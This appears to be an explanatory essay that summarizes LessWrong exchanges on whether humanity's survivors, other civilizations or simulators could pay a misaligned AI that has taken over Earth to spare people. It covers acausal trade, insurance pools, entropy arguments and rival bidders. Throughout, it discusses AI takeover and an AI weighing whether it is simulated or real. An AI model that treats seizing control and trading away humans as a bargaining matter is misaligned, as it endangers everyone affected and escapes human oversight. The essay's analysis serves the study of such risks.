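Greenblatt acknowledges that a success rate of about one in 10 billion is "rough from a trade perspective". Matolcsi likewise told Soares that he could put the true rate at one in a billion. That rate would make his work worthwhile, but it would make it hard to pay for a year's delay.

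This is only a lower limit, because many people's work and many other accidents also affect the outcome. Matolcsi imagines that a nuclear attack on Taiwan might halt chip development while the president of El Salvador, persuaded by a good pitch, legalized successful experiments on designer babies. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that five years of such events could make a difference of only 2<sup>−75</sup>. But for one part in 10 million to pay for a year's delay, the true success rate would have to be about 20 million times the lower limit, and neither Matolcsi nor Greenblatt offers an argument for a rate that high.

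### Where the two sides ended

Matolcsi asked Soares to either accept that the success rate starting from 2024 was probably much higher than 2<sup>−75</sup> or explain why he shouldn't be working on malaria. Soares replied by distinguishing three groups of people.

| Starting point | Could 75 lucky quantum events save humanity? |
|---|---|
| 50 years ago | Very likely, because they could change who was born |
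| 2024, if Earth is in fact doomed | Probably not, but Soares is unsure |
| After people hear the AI's self-replicating factories coming | Very likely not |

Soares said he was thinking of the people who hear the factories when he made his most confident remarks. Those people would want to know that somebody would save them, but he considers them as good as dead. He meant their case as an obvious starting point for asking how much the odds improve further back in time.

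He agreed that, for people alive in 2024, the success rate is well above 2<sup>−75</sup> in some of the worlds he finds plausible, and said those worlds are the ones that give his choices meaning. His best guess was that if Earth is doomed, saving it would take more than 75 events. But he hadn't thought about it in detail, and suspected that somebody might find a cleverer way to use those events.

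Matolcsi still thought that the true rate isn't astronomically low and that Soares hadn't answered the point about malaria. In a later summary, Soares still doubted that successful branches would have much to offer, because he expected humanity to fail in most branches if it failed in one. He didn't consider the exact number decisive, since he thought other bidders mattered more. Matolcsi later privately persuaded him to withdraw a separate objection about whether the successful humans could work out which AIs to pay.

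## Whether payment can reach the right AI

Even if successful humans have enough resources for the deal, they have to give an AI they have never met something it wants. In the comments under *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares points out that the AIs in failed worlds would want different things. If 1 percent of humanity's branches survive, perhaps another 1 percent make paperclips, another 1 percent make giant gold obelisks, and so on. The survivors would struggle to work out what had killed everyone elsewhere, and they would have many more AIs to pay.

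The humans who know most about an AI are the ones who nearly built it. But Soares argues that people who wait until they have exactly the right code have waited too long, and almost all of them die. Survivors whose branch split off long ago know less about which AIs to pay.

In a comment on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, quetzal_rainbow estimated what share of possible misaligned AIs humans could pay. If it takes 100 bits to describe one misaligned AI among all those that people might build, there are 2<sup>100</sup> of them, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. Suppose humans can reach 10<sup>22</sup> stars with one useful planet each. At ten planets per AI, they would run out after paying about one AI in a billion.

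### Paying one AI at random

Matolcsi replied that no single branch has to pay all of the AIs. Each successful branch could spin "a big quantum wheel" and pay whichever AI it landed on. Because the wheel is quantum, every possible result happens in some branch.

To see why this works, suppose that failed worlds have a total measure of 1, successful worlds have a measure of *w*, and each of the 2<sup>100</sup> AIs rules an equal share of the failed worlds. Each successful world offers a fraction *f* of its resources to one AI chosen at random. If a paperclip maximizer's policy is to spare people, then across all branches:

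- It gives up *c* in 1/2<sup>100</sup> of the failed worlds, for a total loss of *c*/2<sup>100</sup>.
- It receives *f* in 1/2<sup>100</sup> of the successful worlds, for a total gain of *w* × *f*/2<sup>100</sup>.

The gain exceeds the loss whenever *w* × *f* exceeds *c*, the same condition as before. The number of possible AIs cancels out.

The AIs don't have to be equally common, as long as the payers choose each one about as often as it occurs. If an AI rules a share *p* of failed worlds and the payers choose it with probability *q*, it should spare people when

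*w* × *f* × *q*/*p* > *c*

If the payers think an AI is half as common as it is, they have to double their offer to persuade it. Matolcsi suggests they could estimate how common each kind of AI is by simulating how people create AIs and seeing which goals result. The payers would still pay the chosen AI only if it would have spared people.

The humans could instead divide the payment among all the AIs. Soares had considered a similar scheme in which successful humans spend a few stars on a mixture of plausible goals, and people in many failed worlds get an asteroid each. He thought it might work if the transaction costs were low enough, but it looked "pretty dicey" to him. If humans set aside one ten-millionth of their 10<sup>22</sup> planets and split it 2<sup>100</sup> ways, each AI would get about 5 million tonnes of matter. An AI with linear returns would value this as much as its chance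 on the wheel, but the humans would have to understand 10<sup>30</sup> goals instead of one.

The commenter avturchin compares random payment to bringing back a dead person by generating a random file that describes a mind. You will almost certainly get somebody else. But if people in enough other branches do the same, one of them will get the person you wanted, and you may have revived someone they were looking for. Similarly, if humans pay the wrong AI, it may be one that humans in another branch wanted to pay.

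### If only one world exists

If there are no other branches, the humans randomly pick one AI that might have existed and pay it. An AI that roughly follows updateless decision theory (UDT) could still accept this deal, as Greenblatt argued.

Suppose humans have a 20 percent chance of success. Before anyone knows the outcome, a particular AI's chance of taking over is 80 percent divided by 2<sup>100</sup>, and its chance of coming up on the wheel is 20 percent divided by 2<sup>100</sup>. The number of AIs cancels again, so *w* is 0.25, the same as if 20 percent of branches succeeded. Matolcsi deferred to Greenblatt on this.

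For an AI that cares only about the actual world, Matolcsi goes back to simulations and argues that the variety of goals isn't a problem there, because the AI only has to believe it is probably in a simulation run by humans.

Matolcsi gives an example with just two AIs, a paperclip maximizer and a corkscrew maximizer. One is in the real world, and aliens in another galaxy are simulating the other. God tells both AIs this, but not which is which. The simulated AI gets ten real planets if it gives up one, while the real AI gets nothing for doing the same. Each AI has an even chance of being the simulated one, so it gains 4.5 planets on average by giving one up. Matolcsi expects both to do so. If the paperclip maximizer is the real one, the aliens have persuaded it to give up a planet without simulating an AI that wants paperclips.

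### Gas in a chamber

Soares thinks the example goes wrong when God tells the AIs that they are the only two and implies that they are about equally real. Without that announcement, an AI would have to estimate how likely simulators were to come up with its particular world, and Soares expects that probability to be almost zero.

His argument also applies to the wheel. Suppose one branch in a billion succeeds. Each successful branch could toss 30 quantum coins to choose one of about a billion failed civilizations, and spend a millionth of its resources on saving that civilization. On average, each failed civilization would receive one part in a quadrillion of a universe, or about 10 million stars. But the humans don't know which civilizations really failed. They can only choose from all the ones they find plausible, most of which never existed in any branch with noticeable measure.

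Soares illustrates this with gas that somebody compressed into the corner of a chamber long ago and that has since spread out. From its pressure and temperature, you can easily generate a plausible arrangement of its molecules. But if you ran that arrangement backwards, the molecules would almost certainly not gather in the corner. For a mole of gas that started in one half of the chamber, only about one plausible arrangement in 2 to the power of 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> would return there, because each molecule halves the odds.

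Generating an arrangement from ten minutes ago and simulating forward hardly helps, because the gas had already spread out almost as much by then. You would have to start with the gas in the corner to get only arrangements that could really have occurred. For civilizations, Soares thinks this would mean starting near the Big Bang and simulating much of the quantum multiverse.

The difference between the plausible histories and the real ones can be measured as entropy, which counts how many bits it takes to pick out one possibility. If the payers' guesses have *N* more bits of entropy than the real histories, only one guess in 2<sup>*N*</sup> is real, and the condition for the deal becomes

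*w* × *f* / 2<sup>*N*</sup> > *c*

Suppose that humans keep control in 20 percent of worlds and the AI takes over in the other 80 percent. Humans offer one part in 10 million, and sparing people delays the AI by a year, which loses it one part in 5 billion. The offer is then worth 125 times what the AI gives up. Seven extra bits would ruin the deal, because they would divide the offer's value by 2<sup>7</sup>, or 128.

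Soares thought even payers who used a ten-millionth of the universe to improve their guesses would do very well to get within 50 bits, and could easily be 1,000 bits off. If they were 50 bits off and the success rate was one in a billion, everything the successful humans owned would be worth less than a tenth of a star to the AI. If they were 1,000 bits off, it would be worth practically nothing.

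The comparison with gas probably makes the problem look harder than it is. A paperclip maximizer doesn't care whether the payers know who built it or what its planet's coastlines look like, as long as they make paperclips. If paperclip maximizers are about as common in the imagined histories as in the real ones, the payers can pay them in full without imagining any real history correctly. But Soares also expects the payers to be wrong about the AIs' goals. If small accidents in training make an AI want one exact molecular shape, people who don't know about those accidents may never make that shape.

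### What the AI knows about its own world

Matolcsi's main answer is that the AI is just as unsure as the payers about which histories are real. Soares divided the probability of being in a simulation by 2<sup>*N*</sup>, because simulators would be so unlikely to choose this particular world. Matolcsi says the AI must divide the probability that its world is real by the same factor, since as far as it can tell, physics was just as unlikely to produce this world.

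Suppose half of civilizations succeed in controlling advanced AI, and each of these runs two simulations in which an AI takes over. A young AI knows only these facts and that a civilization with one planet created it. For every 100 civilizations, there are 50 real misaligned AIs and 100 simulated ones. The AI should therefore put the chance that it is in a simulation at 2/3.

The AI then learns that gravity on its planet is 9.8 metres per second squared, that its makers have two eyes, and its creator's name. Some of these facts might be very unusual in real worlds, but the AI doesn't know that. It finds them equally surprising whether its world is real or simulated, so its credence should stay at 2/3. If it could trade one planet for ten, it should easily accept.

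This answer depends on the AI not knowing more than the payers about real worlds. Suppose half of real civilizations have two-eyed makers, but the simulators mistakenly put two-eyed makers in only one simulation in 1,024. An AI that knew both figures and saw that its makers had two eyes would lower its chance of being in a simulation from 2/3 to about 0.4 percent, and would refuse to give up one planet for the offer of ten. Matolcsi agrees that humans would be in trouble if the AI knew this much, but sees no reason why a young AI should understand the distribution of real civilizations better than a superintelligence with galaxies to study.

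The payers could also avoid inventing histories by adopting Matolcsi's fallback, which is to use real planets where life evolves until it builds AI. Any misaligned AI there would get its goals from a real history.

### Simpler explanations

The commenter dxu objected that even an AI with no special knowledge should favour the real world as the simpler explanation of what it observes. The objection uses Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that no real computer could carry out in full. The method assigns a weight to every program that could produce what an observer has seen, and each extra bit of length halves a program's weight.

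A program that puts the AI in the real world has to model the quantum multiverse and find the AI in one of its branches. A program that puts the AI in a simulation has to model the multiverse, find a branch with a spacefaring civilization, and then find the right simulation within that civilization. The second program should be longer and so less likely. There may be many programs of the second kind, but dxu doubted that their number would make up for their length, since simulations happen later, when there are exponentially more branches to search, and few would contain exactly the right simulation.

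Matolcsi thought the two programs would be about equally long. Each has to specify a branch, a planet (Earth or the one with the computer), and the AI's time and place on Earth or in the simulation. If the payers used living planets instead of computers, the AI would have even less reason to think it was on Earth. Soares replied that this would be right if the simulators could run only one simulation. If they have 2<sup>*N*</sup> to choose from, the program for the simulated AI needs another *N* bits to specify which one they ran.

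Soares also defended the AI's confidence that its world is real. The AI can't simulate the universe from the Big Bang to check that its apparent past happened, but no other explanation is nearly as simple. An AI in an imagined history would reason the same way and be wrong, but Soares wasn't worried about mistakes by AIs that don't exist. He admitted that this felt like an "inelegant hack", and that nobody has a good theory of how a mind much smaller than the universe should reason.

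The defence looks weaker when simulators run some of the imagined histories. In Matolcsi's example, two thirds of the misaligned AIs that exist are in simulations. If all the AIs conclude that they are real, those two thirds will be wrong.

Whether a simulation is the more complicated explanation also depends on who runs it. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* points out that if another universe has simpler laws than ours, the shortest program that produces our observations might run that universe and find us in a simulation there. This weakens dxu's objection in general, but it doesn't help humans much, because their descendants would run simulations under the same laws of physics as the failed worlds. Beings in the simpler universe might also want something other than humanity's survival. In a follow-up post, *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, Matolcsi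 argues that simulators could influence an AI's predictions even if it didn't use Solomonoff induction.

### The bet and the concession

By this point, Matolcsi thought they were talking past each other and offered to bet $100. One or three judges they both trusted would read either the discussion or a four-paragraph summary of the two views and decide who was right. Soares agreed to bet $100 that at least two of three judges would side with him about the example with God and the two AIs.

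They never held the bet, because Matolcsi changed Soares's mind while they were privately working out the terms. Soares conceded two points:

- The simulators' choices don't have to have more entropy than real histories in any way that matters. For example, simulators could look for species evolving in their own territory and wait until one was about to launch a misaligned AI. They would then have a real sample.
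- Even if the simulators invent their histories, misaligned AIs should accept the offer as long as the simulations are convincing. If they all accept, they control more of reality in total, so each can expect to gain. This assumes that the AIs can't tell which situation they are in, and that they know of no difference between the goals of real and simulated AIs.

Soares called his earlier argument that simulators couldn't aim their payments at real enough AIs "straightforwardly incorrect".

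The two points give the AI different reasons to accept. When the payers sample from real histories, each kind of AI that gives up planets in failed worlds gets paid in successful ones. When they invent the histories, real AIs may give up planets while imaginary kinds of AI collect nearly all the rewards. In that case, a real AI accepts only because it doesn't know it is real, so the rule that it must bind itself before finding out becomes much more important.

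Soares didn't concede that humans could expect a pleasant future. He still thought the scheme amounted to an AI selling its makers to nearby aliens, some of whom might want humans for strange reasons. Matolcsi also proposed running invented simulations, in case an AI explored its reachable universe and found no friendly aliens. An AI that knew civilizations ran such simulations would still have a reason to spare people.

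Soares's concession didn't satisfy dxu, who argued in a later comment that most of the histories simulators might invent would never be run anywhere. An ideal reasoner could work out exactly which worlds simulators were likely to run and, if its own wasn't among them, correctly conclude that it was real. But dxu acknowledged that this required telling a very good simulation from a perfect one, which no limited mind could do, and wasn't sure how far the argument applied to actual AIs.

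Soares agreed that the entropy argument suggests even superintelligent simulators would find it hard to fool a superintelligence about where it was, unless they constantly interfered with its attempts to check. If they couldn't fool it, they would have far less to bargain with, except when dealing with AIs actually made by evolved species. He considered the point mostly moot because simulators could still interfere. In addition, Matolcsi's simulators would only need to fool a young AI.

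## Pooling the risk with other civilizations

If humanity fails in nearly all of its branches, the few that succeed may have too few resources to help the rest, but other species might do better. In the comments under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Greenblatt gives an estimate he considers conservative. If evolved life ends up with 1 percent of all resources, counted by measure, and uses a millionth of its share to save aliens from being killed, misaligned AIs would receive about one part in 100 million of all resources.

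By Ord's figures, this is about 50 times what an AI loses from a year's delay. But it's only a third of what the AI would lose if aliens were 100 million light-years away on every side, and a hundredth of what it would want for accepting a one-in-a-million risk of losing to the survivors. Elsewhere, Greenblatt guesses that evolved life controls about half of all resources. If it controls only a thousandth and pays a millionth of that, the payment would still make up for five years' delay.

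Soares was willing to assume the 1 percent, but he doubted that successful species would spend a millionth of their resources on aliens in general when they could help populations more like themselves. He also didn't see why updateless decision theory (UDT) would tell them to. Greenblatt partly conceded this. He had mostly been thinking of a species that pays for its own failed branches, and the argument for that is clearer. He then described a version in which species have a selfish reason to pay for one another.

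### Three planets

In this version, species that don't yet know whether they will control their AI form an insurance pool. Each adopts the policy that if it succeeds, it will pay for the survival of species that fail, as long as those species would have done the same. Like the original deal, this is a form of acausal trade.

Greenblatt's example has three planets of equal measure, each with evolved life. They are in the same universe, so whoever takes control of them will eventually be able to meet and trade. Each species has a 50 percent risk of an AI takeover, independent of the others, and all of them know this. Each would give at most a thousandth of its future resources to avoid dying.

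The pool cuts each species' probability of dying from 1/2 to 1/8, because a species then dies only if all three fail (1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2).

| Planets that succeed | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/8 | Nobody needs help |
| 2 | 3/8 | Two winners share the payment for one failed planet |
| 1 | 3/8 | One winner pays for two failed planets |
| 0 | 1/8 | Everyone dies |

Each species has a 3/8 chance of failing and being rescued, which lowers its risk of death by 37.5 percentage points. In return, it has a 3/8 chance of succeeding and having to give up at most a thousandth of its resources.

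The AIs should also accept. Suppose the planets have equal resources and every winner gives the full thousandth. An AI that has taken over one planet has a 1/4 chance that both of the others succeeded and will give it two thousandths in total. It has a 1/2 chance that only one succeeded and will split a thousandth between two AIs, and a 1/4 chance that it gets nothing. On average it gets 0.00075 of a winner's resources, almost 4 million times what it loses from a year's delay, so the winners could offer far less.

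Greenblatt thinks species with an 80 to 90 percent risk would still want such a deal, though they would have to pay more. If the risk is 85 percent, all three planets fail 61 percent of the time, and a pool would need 29 planets to bring the chance that all of them fail below 1 percent. In a very large pool, about 15 percent of planets would succeed, and they could pay for a year's delay on all the others with one part in 880 million of what they own.

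### When everyone fails together

A company can insure houses against fire because they don't all burn down at once. The pool likewise depends on some civilizations succeeding when others fail.

To see how much this matters, suppose there is a probability *r* that a single coin toss decides the fate of all three planets. Otherwise, their fates are independent. Each species still has a 50 percent risk of a takeover, but its chance of dying with the pool is now

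*r*/2 + (1 − *r*)/8

| Probability *r* of a shared fate | Chance of dying without the pool | Chance of dying with the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 31.3% |
| 90% | 50% | 46.3% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

Adding planets reduces only the second part of the formula. However many join, the chance of dying can't fall below *r*/2.

Soares thinks there is a decent chance that failures are extremely correlated. In many of the worlds where he expects humanity to die, Yudkowsky's fictional human civilization dath ilan, which is far better organized than ours, could make a safe superintelligence, but Earth is nowhere near able to. He thinks pooling risk with aliens who are just as badly prepared would help Earth little more than pooling with every branch of humanity from the past 12,000 years.

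Greenblatt replies that even if different species' outcomes are strongly correlated, they are unlikely to all fail. He asks Soares to imagine all the civilizations that seem about as competent as ours, and assumes that Soares would give each an 85 percent risk of an AI takeover. Even in the worst tenth of cases, where the problem turns out to be very hard, Greenblatt would expect more than one in a thousand of these civilizations to keep control. He himself estimates a 35 percent risk overall and expects 30 percent to succeed even in the worst tenth of cases, though he hadn't thought about these numbers carefully.

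If one civilization in a thousand succeeds and gives the AIs a thousandth of what it owns, each AI gets about a millionth of a universe, which is 5,000 times what it loses from a year's delay. If the successful civilizations give only the one part in 10 million that Matolcsi hopes to raise from humans, they can compensate each AI for half a year's delay.

Summarizing Greenblatt's argument, Soares supposed that one civilization in a thousand succeeds and pays a millionth of its resources. He then divided the payment by another 1,000 to allow for distance, transaction costs and the need to beat other offers. That leaves one part in a trillion for each failed world, about enough for brain scans but too little for a two-day delay.

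A payment too small to cover the AI's full loss could still save some people. Soares suggests that an AI might toss quantum coins and let humanity live in only a fraction of the resulting branches. If the pool offers one part in a trillion and the AI loses one part in 5 billion from a year's delay, the AI would break even by sparing people in about one branch in 200. Soares warns that the real fraction could be so small that people would find it no more relevant than the possibility of waking up in a simulation after a car crash.

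Greenblatt also thinks more competent aliens might rescue humans even if every species like ours fails, although he thinks this is even worse to rely on. Habryka disagrees, but hasn't thought about it very hard.

### The smoker with a tumour

Soares accepts that the three species would join the pool if they had no other options. But the competent ones could work out that they are competent by thinking a little longer, and would then have no reason to stay. He compares humanity to a lifelong smoker who already has a tumour the size of a grapefruit in his throat. Nobody would share a cancer insurance pool with him, though some people might donate towards his treatment out of charity.

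The smoker could argue that everyone would have wanted to pool the risk before checking their throats for tumours, so the others should help him now. The others can reply that they don't smoke. In this analogy, smoking stands for a civilization's incompetence, and the tumour represents its approaching death by AI.

Insurers call this problem adverse selection. Greenblatt imagines that by thinking for a while, each civilization could learn whether its risk is 99.99999 percent or 0.0000001 percent. Suppose half are in each group. If they all stay in the pool, the winners can pay for a year's delay with about one part in 5 billion of their resources. If the safe civilizations leave, only one in 10 million of the rest will succeed, and each winner will have to pay one part in 500, twice the most that the species in the example would give.

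Greenblatt thinks this is exactly the sort of case UDT was meant to solve. He compares it to counterfactual mugging with the coin replaced by a digit of pi. The predictor makes the offer without knowing the 20th digit, then asks for money depending on whether it is odd. You could look the digit up, but an agent following UDT pays even if it already knows it has lost. Similarly, every civilization would prefer that they all make the deal before any of them investigates its own competence.

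The smoker would have wanted to join the pool when he was ten. Greenblatt imagines a society of selfish people who each have a one in ten chance of growing up to own a galaxy. If a child can get very good health insurance by agreeing to give up a millionth of any galaxy they come to own, many children should accept. Real people do something similar when they buy life insurance young. They don't insure their whole future income, which Greenblatt attributes to irrationality, legal problems and adverse selection.

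The analogy leaves out enforcement. A court can make a rich adult pay what they owe under an insurance contract, but nobody can make a successful species pay. The pool depends on the species still thinking it rational to pay after it learns that it was never in much danger. Matolcsi agrees that the most competent civilizations have no incentive to take part once they know how competent they are. He hopes they will act as though they had signed a contract before they knew.

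Matolcsi wondered whether civilizations in universes of different sizes could insure each other in the same way. Each would spend a tiny fraction of its own universe to rescue civilizations in smaller ones, hoping that somebody in a larger universe was doing the same for it. The arrangement would break down once the civilization in the largest universe learned that no universe was larger. Greenblatt didn't think this would quite work, and expected that payers would have to pay more to save people in places with higher measure.

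### An offer that is void if you think too hard

If Soares were the traveller at the cash machine in Parfit's hitchhiker, he would pay because when he imagines not paying, he imagines dying in the desert. He doesn't think this kind of decision theory is about honouring commitments made in ignorance. He expects some competent civilizations to reason as he does, and so to look for points where their own history could have gone wrong, search for beings who could save them in those branches, and pay those beings.

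Such a civilization would have better uses for its insurance budget than insuring humanity. If it contained a few rogues with a small chance of starting an uprising and launching an AI too early, it could probably work out exactly what that AI would want and make it an offer directly. Humans can't see the aliens or make their decisions depend on whether the aliens pay. They can only say that they intend to pay the AIs of some unknown species. Soares expects the civilization to find so many opportunities closer to home that it never insures humanity.

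He also asks why the aliens should pay an AI at all. They could instead recreate a lost population on their own computers, in a rescue simulation. This would save transaction costs, and working out whom to recreate may not be much harder than working out what the AI wants. However, a simulation wouldn't save the original people, and Greenblatt's species want to avoid dying.

Soares answers the pi example by saying that the predictor is buying a decision that doesn't depend on a particular fact. You should sell if the payment is worth more to you than using the fact, which it easily is with the usual sums for counterfactual mugging.

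A civilization's competence is much harder to ignore, because it affects how well the civilization reasons about everything, including this offer. Soares thinks the pool looks like a contract that becomes void if you read the fine print or think about it too carefully. Competent civilizations would rightly suspect that somebody was trying to cheat them. He expects nearly every civilization that accepts to be about as doomed as humanity, and to bring far more failed branches into the pool than successful ones.

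Greenblatt replied that he wasn't trying to trick civilizations that are clearly more competent than ours. If Soares gives humanity a 15 percent chance of keeping control, then humanity could well be one of the payers. Nobody needs to settle the terms today, because only the civilizations that keep control will have to carry them out. Greenblatt also thought Soares was looking for flaws in one scheme, when it would be enough for the winners to find any scheme that worked. Since people care so much about not dying, and keeping them alive takes so few resources, there should be a great deal to gain.

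This reply deals with adverse selection by limiting the pool to civilizations that look equally competent, but it makes the problem of correlated failure worse, because civilizations that look alike probably share many weaknesses. A more varied pool is more likely to contain some winners, but those winners are also more likely to be species that could have seen they didn't need insurance.

Soares also worried that very different species, even if they paid, might buy the wrong thing. For example, they might have the AI give every human freedom and a budget of wishes, in a way that many humans wouldn't survive.

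### Who makes the deal

In a later comment, James Faville pointed out that Greenblatt and Soares sometimes wrote as if species like present-day humanity would join the pool themselves. Humans can't make their decisions depend on what distant aliens do, and they can't rescue anyone. Their successor, probably a safe superintelligence, could do both, and it takes part in the deal even if humanity never builds it.

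If Faville is right, Soares's comparison with a void contract is much weaker. A species' competence may be tied to its own reasoning, but there is no obvious reason for it to be tied to its successor's reasoning. The successor could consider all of a civilization's physical history yet ignore the logical facts that determine what sort of AI such a history leads to. Faville thinks this would be much like ignoring a digit of pi.

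The other parties would have to trade with an AI that might not exist. Faville considers this normal for an updateless agent, as long as the terms make up for the risk. Such an agent would judge the trade by humanity's chance of succeeding before anyone knew the outcome, perhaps 15 percent, rather than by a success rate of 2<sup>−75</sup> among humanity's branches. If humanity's successor would give a thousandth of its resources, the agent would value the promise at 0.00015 of a universe.

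A species that wants insurance has more reason to be choosy about its partners, because it is trying to avoid a bad outcome in the real world and a partner that doesn't exist there can't help. But partners who badly want to survive may offer very good terms, and including ones that might not exist gives an agent more offers to choose from.

Faville lists several ways the trade could still fail. The other agents might have better uses for their resources or find it too hard to locate humanity's successor. The successor might also make the resources it gave them less valuable by restricting their use. Faville also isn't sure how many AIs built on Earth would follow UDT. He guesses that if nothing that takes fewer resources saves humanity from a misaligned AI, there is a 30 percent chance that some kind of insurance trade will save a substantial part of it.

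Greenblatt made a wild guess that insurance schemes were 35 percent likely to matter on his own view of the risk, and 20 percent likely on Soares's. He thought kindness was more likely than trade or insurance to keep humanity alive.

### Correlated decisions and charity

Species might also help each other without any insurance. Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) starts from the idea that a player in a prisoner's dilemma should cooperate with a sufficiently similar opponent, because this makes it more likely that the opponent will cooperate too. Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality. If the universe is large enough, it probably contains many civilizations that reason as we do, and taking their values into account makes it more likely that they take ours into account.

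*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) describes how agents with different goals could gain if each pursued a mixture of everyone's goals in its part of the universe, instead of only its own goals. The reasoning appeals to agents that treat their choices as evidence about what similar agents will choose, as evidential decision theory recommends. Some variants of causal decision theory also allow it.

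To see when cooperation is worthwhile, suppose that an agent gives up *a* by helping with another agent's goals and would gain *b* if the other agent helped in return. Let *d* be how much more likely the other is to help if the first one does. The first agent should help if

*d* × *b* > *a*

If a civilization would gain ten times what it gives up, its choice to help must raise the other civilization's chance of helping by more than 10 percentage points to be worthwhile.

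A species that reasons this way can help others even when it already knows it has won, whereas a member of the insurance pool has to act as though it were still ignorant. Its choice to help is evidence that winners elsewhere are helping with its goals. If it wants humans in other worlds to live, those winners may pay AIs to spare them. It also doesn't have to check what a particular failed species would have done. But there must be enough agents whose choices are correlated with its own, and a misaligned AI may reason quite differently from an evolved species. Faville gives a 15 percent chance that humanity survives through something like this, and another 10 percent for related schemes that differ more.

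| Arrangement | Why a winner helps | Whom it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance pool | Helping was the best policy before it knew that it would win | Species that would have helped it |
| Correlated decisions | Its choice is evidence that similar agents elsewhere will help with its goals | Agents whose goals are part of the compromise |
| Charity | It cares about those who failed | Anyone it cares about |

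Charity could save a species that could never have repaid anyone. In the discussion under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Soares observes that people who say they would rescue aliens killed by AIs don't usually add that the aliens must have been willing to do the same for humans. He takes this as a sign that kindness motivates them rather than a binding trade. He therefore thinks humanity is more likely to depend on what aliens happen to want than on an insurance contract, though he concedes that the share of aliens who would pay because of a contract isn't vanishingly small.

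### Choosing different paths on purpose

If winners will rescue losers, civilizations may want to avoid all making the same mistake. A 2025 post on LessWrong asks in its title, *If one surviving civilization can rescue others, shouldn't civilizations randomize?*

Suppose there are two ways to build a superintelligence, and the same one is safe for every civilization. Plan A has a 70 percent chance of being the safe one and plan B has a 30 percent chance. If every civilization chooses plan A, there is a 30 percent chance that they all die. If each instead chooses at random, with a one in ten chance of picking plan B, some will survive whichever plan is safe. Nine tenths succeed if plan A is safe, and one tenth if plan B is. In the second case, the survivors can pay for a year's delay in all the failed worlds with about one part in 560 million of their resources.

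In return, the civilizations would give up some control of the universe. On average, 66 percent of them would succeed instead of 70 percent. A total utilitarian might not accept that loss, but someone who mainly wants people to stay alive probably would. Each civilization that picked plan B would also lower its own chance of success from 70 to 30 percent, which makes sense only if it expects the others to rescue it.

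Humanity could try this without aliens by flipping a quantum coin, so that it followed plan A in some branches and plan B in others. This would help only if humanity were able to carry out at least one of the plans. If people were too careless to carry out either safely, nearly all the branches would still fail.

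## Other buyers who could outbid humanity

An AI that would gain by sparing humanity might gain more by doing something else with it. Soares agrees that a deal is worthwhile for a misaligned AI whenever humans offer it more than it loses by sparing them, but he expects other parties to make better offers. In the comments under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, he lists competing offers among the main obstacles to the deal. He guesses that the fate of human minds after a takeover depends more on whether aliens buy copies of them than on anything humans in other branches offer.

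Matolcsi had raised a similar worry about simulations. The AI might think of so many possible simulators, with so many different wishes, that it stopped guessing and did what it wanted. Or it might obey whichever simulators seemed most likely, friendly or not. Soares answers that most rival offers probably wouldn't come from simulators, because anyone who can predict the AI and pay it somewhere else can make it an offer.

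### When one offer rules out another

Most offers don't conflict. A paperclip maximizer with 10<sup>22</sup> planets can leave Earth to humans and cover another planet with gold obelisks for another buyer. Because it has linear returns, it should accept every offer that gives it more than it loses. A billion buyers who each wanted one planet would together take one part in 10 trillion of its planets.

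A rival bid is an offer that the AI can't accept while also sparing people. The buyer might want Earth's rock, want the AI to start colonizing space immediately, or want the people themselves for some purpose they wouldn't survive.

Let *B* be what a rival bid is worth to the AI, and *c*<sub>R</sub> what the AI gives up by serving the rival. The human offer is worth *w* × *f*, and sparing people takes *c*. The AI spares people only if it gains more that way:

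*w* × *f* − *c* > *B* − *c*<sub>R</sub>

If both uses of Earth take the same amount from the AI, *c* and *c*<sub>R</sub> cancel, and humans have to offer more than the rival's bid, *B*, rather than just more than the sparing cost.

Suppose that some aliens want Earth as a monument, with nobody living on it, and that preserving it would delay the AI by a year, as sparing people would. The aliens' worlds have twice the measure of the failed ones, and they offer one part in a billion of what they own, so *B* is 0.000000002. If *w* is 0.25, humans must offer more than one part in 125 million. Without the aliens, a tenth as much, one part in 1.25 billion, would have been enough. Humans would still win easily if they raised the one part in 10 million that Matolcsi hopes for.

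Bids from different buyers can also add up. If one wants Earth's oceans and another wants its iron core, the AI could serve both, and their combined bids might beat humanity's even if neither would on its own. Bids to spare humanity can be combined too. Humans in several branches, members of an insurance pool and aliens acting out of kindness all want people left alive, and the AI can collect from all of them for sparing people once.

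Greenblatt thinks that with an AI of this kind, the deal works if everyone's payments for rescues, weighted by measure, total more than the AIs give up. He concludes that the number of other simulators doesn't matter. This is right as long as the other simulators' wishes are compatible with sparing people.

Humanity could much more easily lose an AI to a competitor if the AI obeys only the simulator it considers most likely. If it gives human simulators a 10 percent chance and obelisk-loving aliens an 11 percent chance, it builds obelisks and ignores the humans, although it could have satisfied both. Greenblatt expects other parties to take everything from such an AI, in which case humans would do better to bargain with whoever ended up with the resources.

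### Staples for paperclips

Soares gives the example of a competing AI in another failed branch that offers to turn its last two planets into paperclips if the paperclip maximizer turns its own last planet into staples. The competing AI's branch may also have more measure than the branch of the humans who want to be saved.

Two AIs that both have linear returns and care equally about all branches can't both gain from this swap. Suppose the paperclip maximizer's branch has a measure of 1 and the staple maximizer's branch has a measure of *m*. The paperclip maximizer gives up 1 and receives 2*m*, while the staple maximizer does the reverse, so the first gains only if *m* is more than a half and the second only if *m* is less than a half. Offering three planets instead of two only moves the threshold to a third.

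Humans can make an attractive offer because they want their first planet much more than their billionth. To outbid them, an AI would usually need to want something in this particular world about as strongly.

TsviBT argued that "everybody wants to eat Earth," and compared asking an AI to leave it alone to asking for someone's Thneed, the garment that everyone supposedly needs in Dr. Seuss's *The Lorax*. If you give me your Thneed, you lose exactly what I gain, and we have both wasted effort on the exchange. Matolcsi replied that he wants to keep Earth far more than most AIs want to use it, and would give ten distant planets for it. TsviBT then withdrew a claim that humans with a tenth of the resources could save at most a tenth of the Earths.

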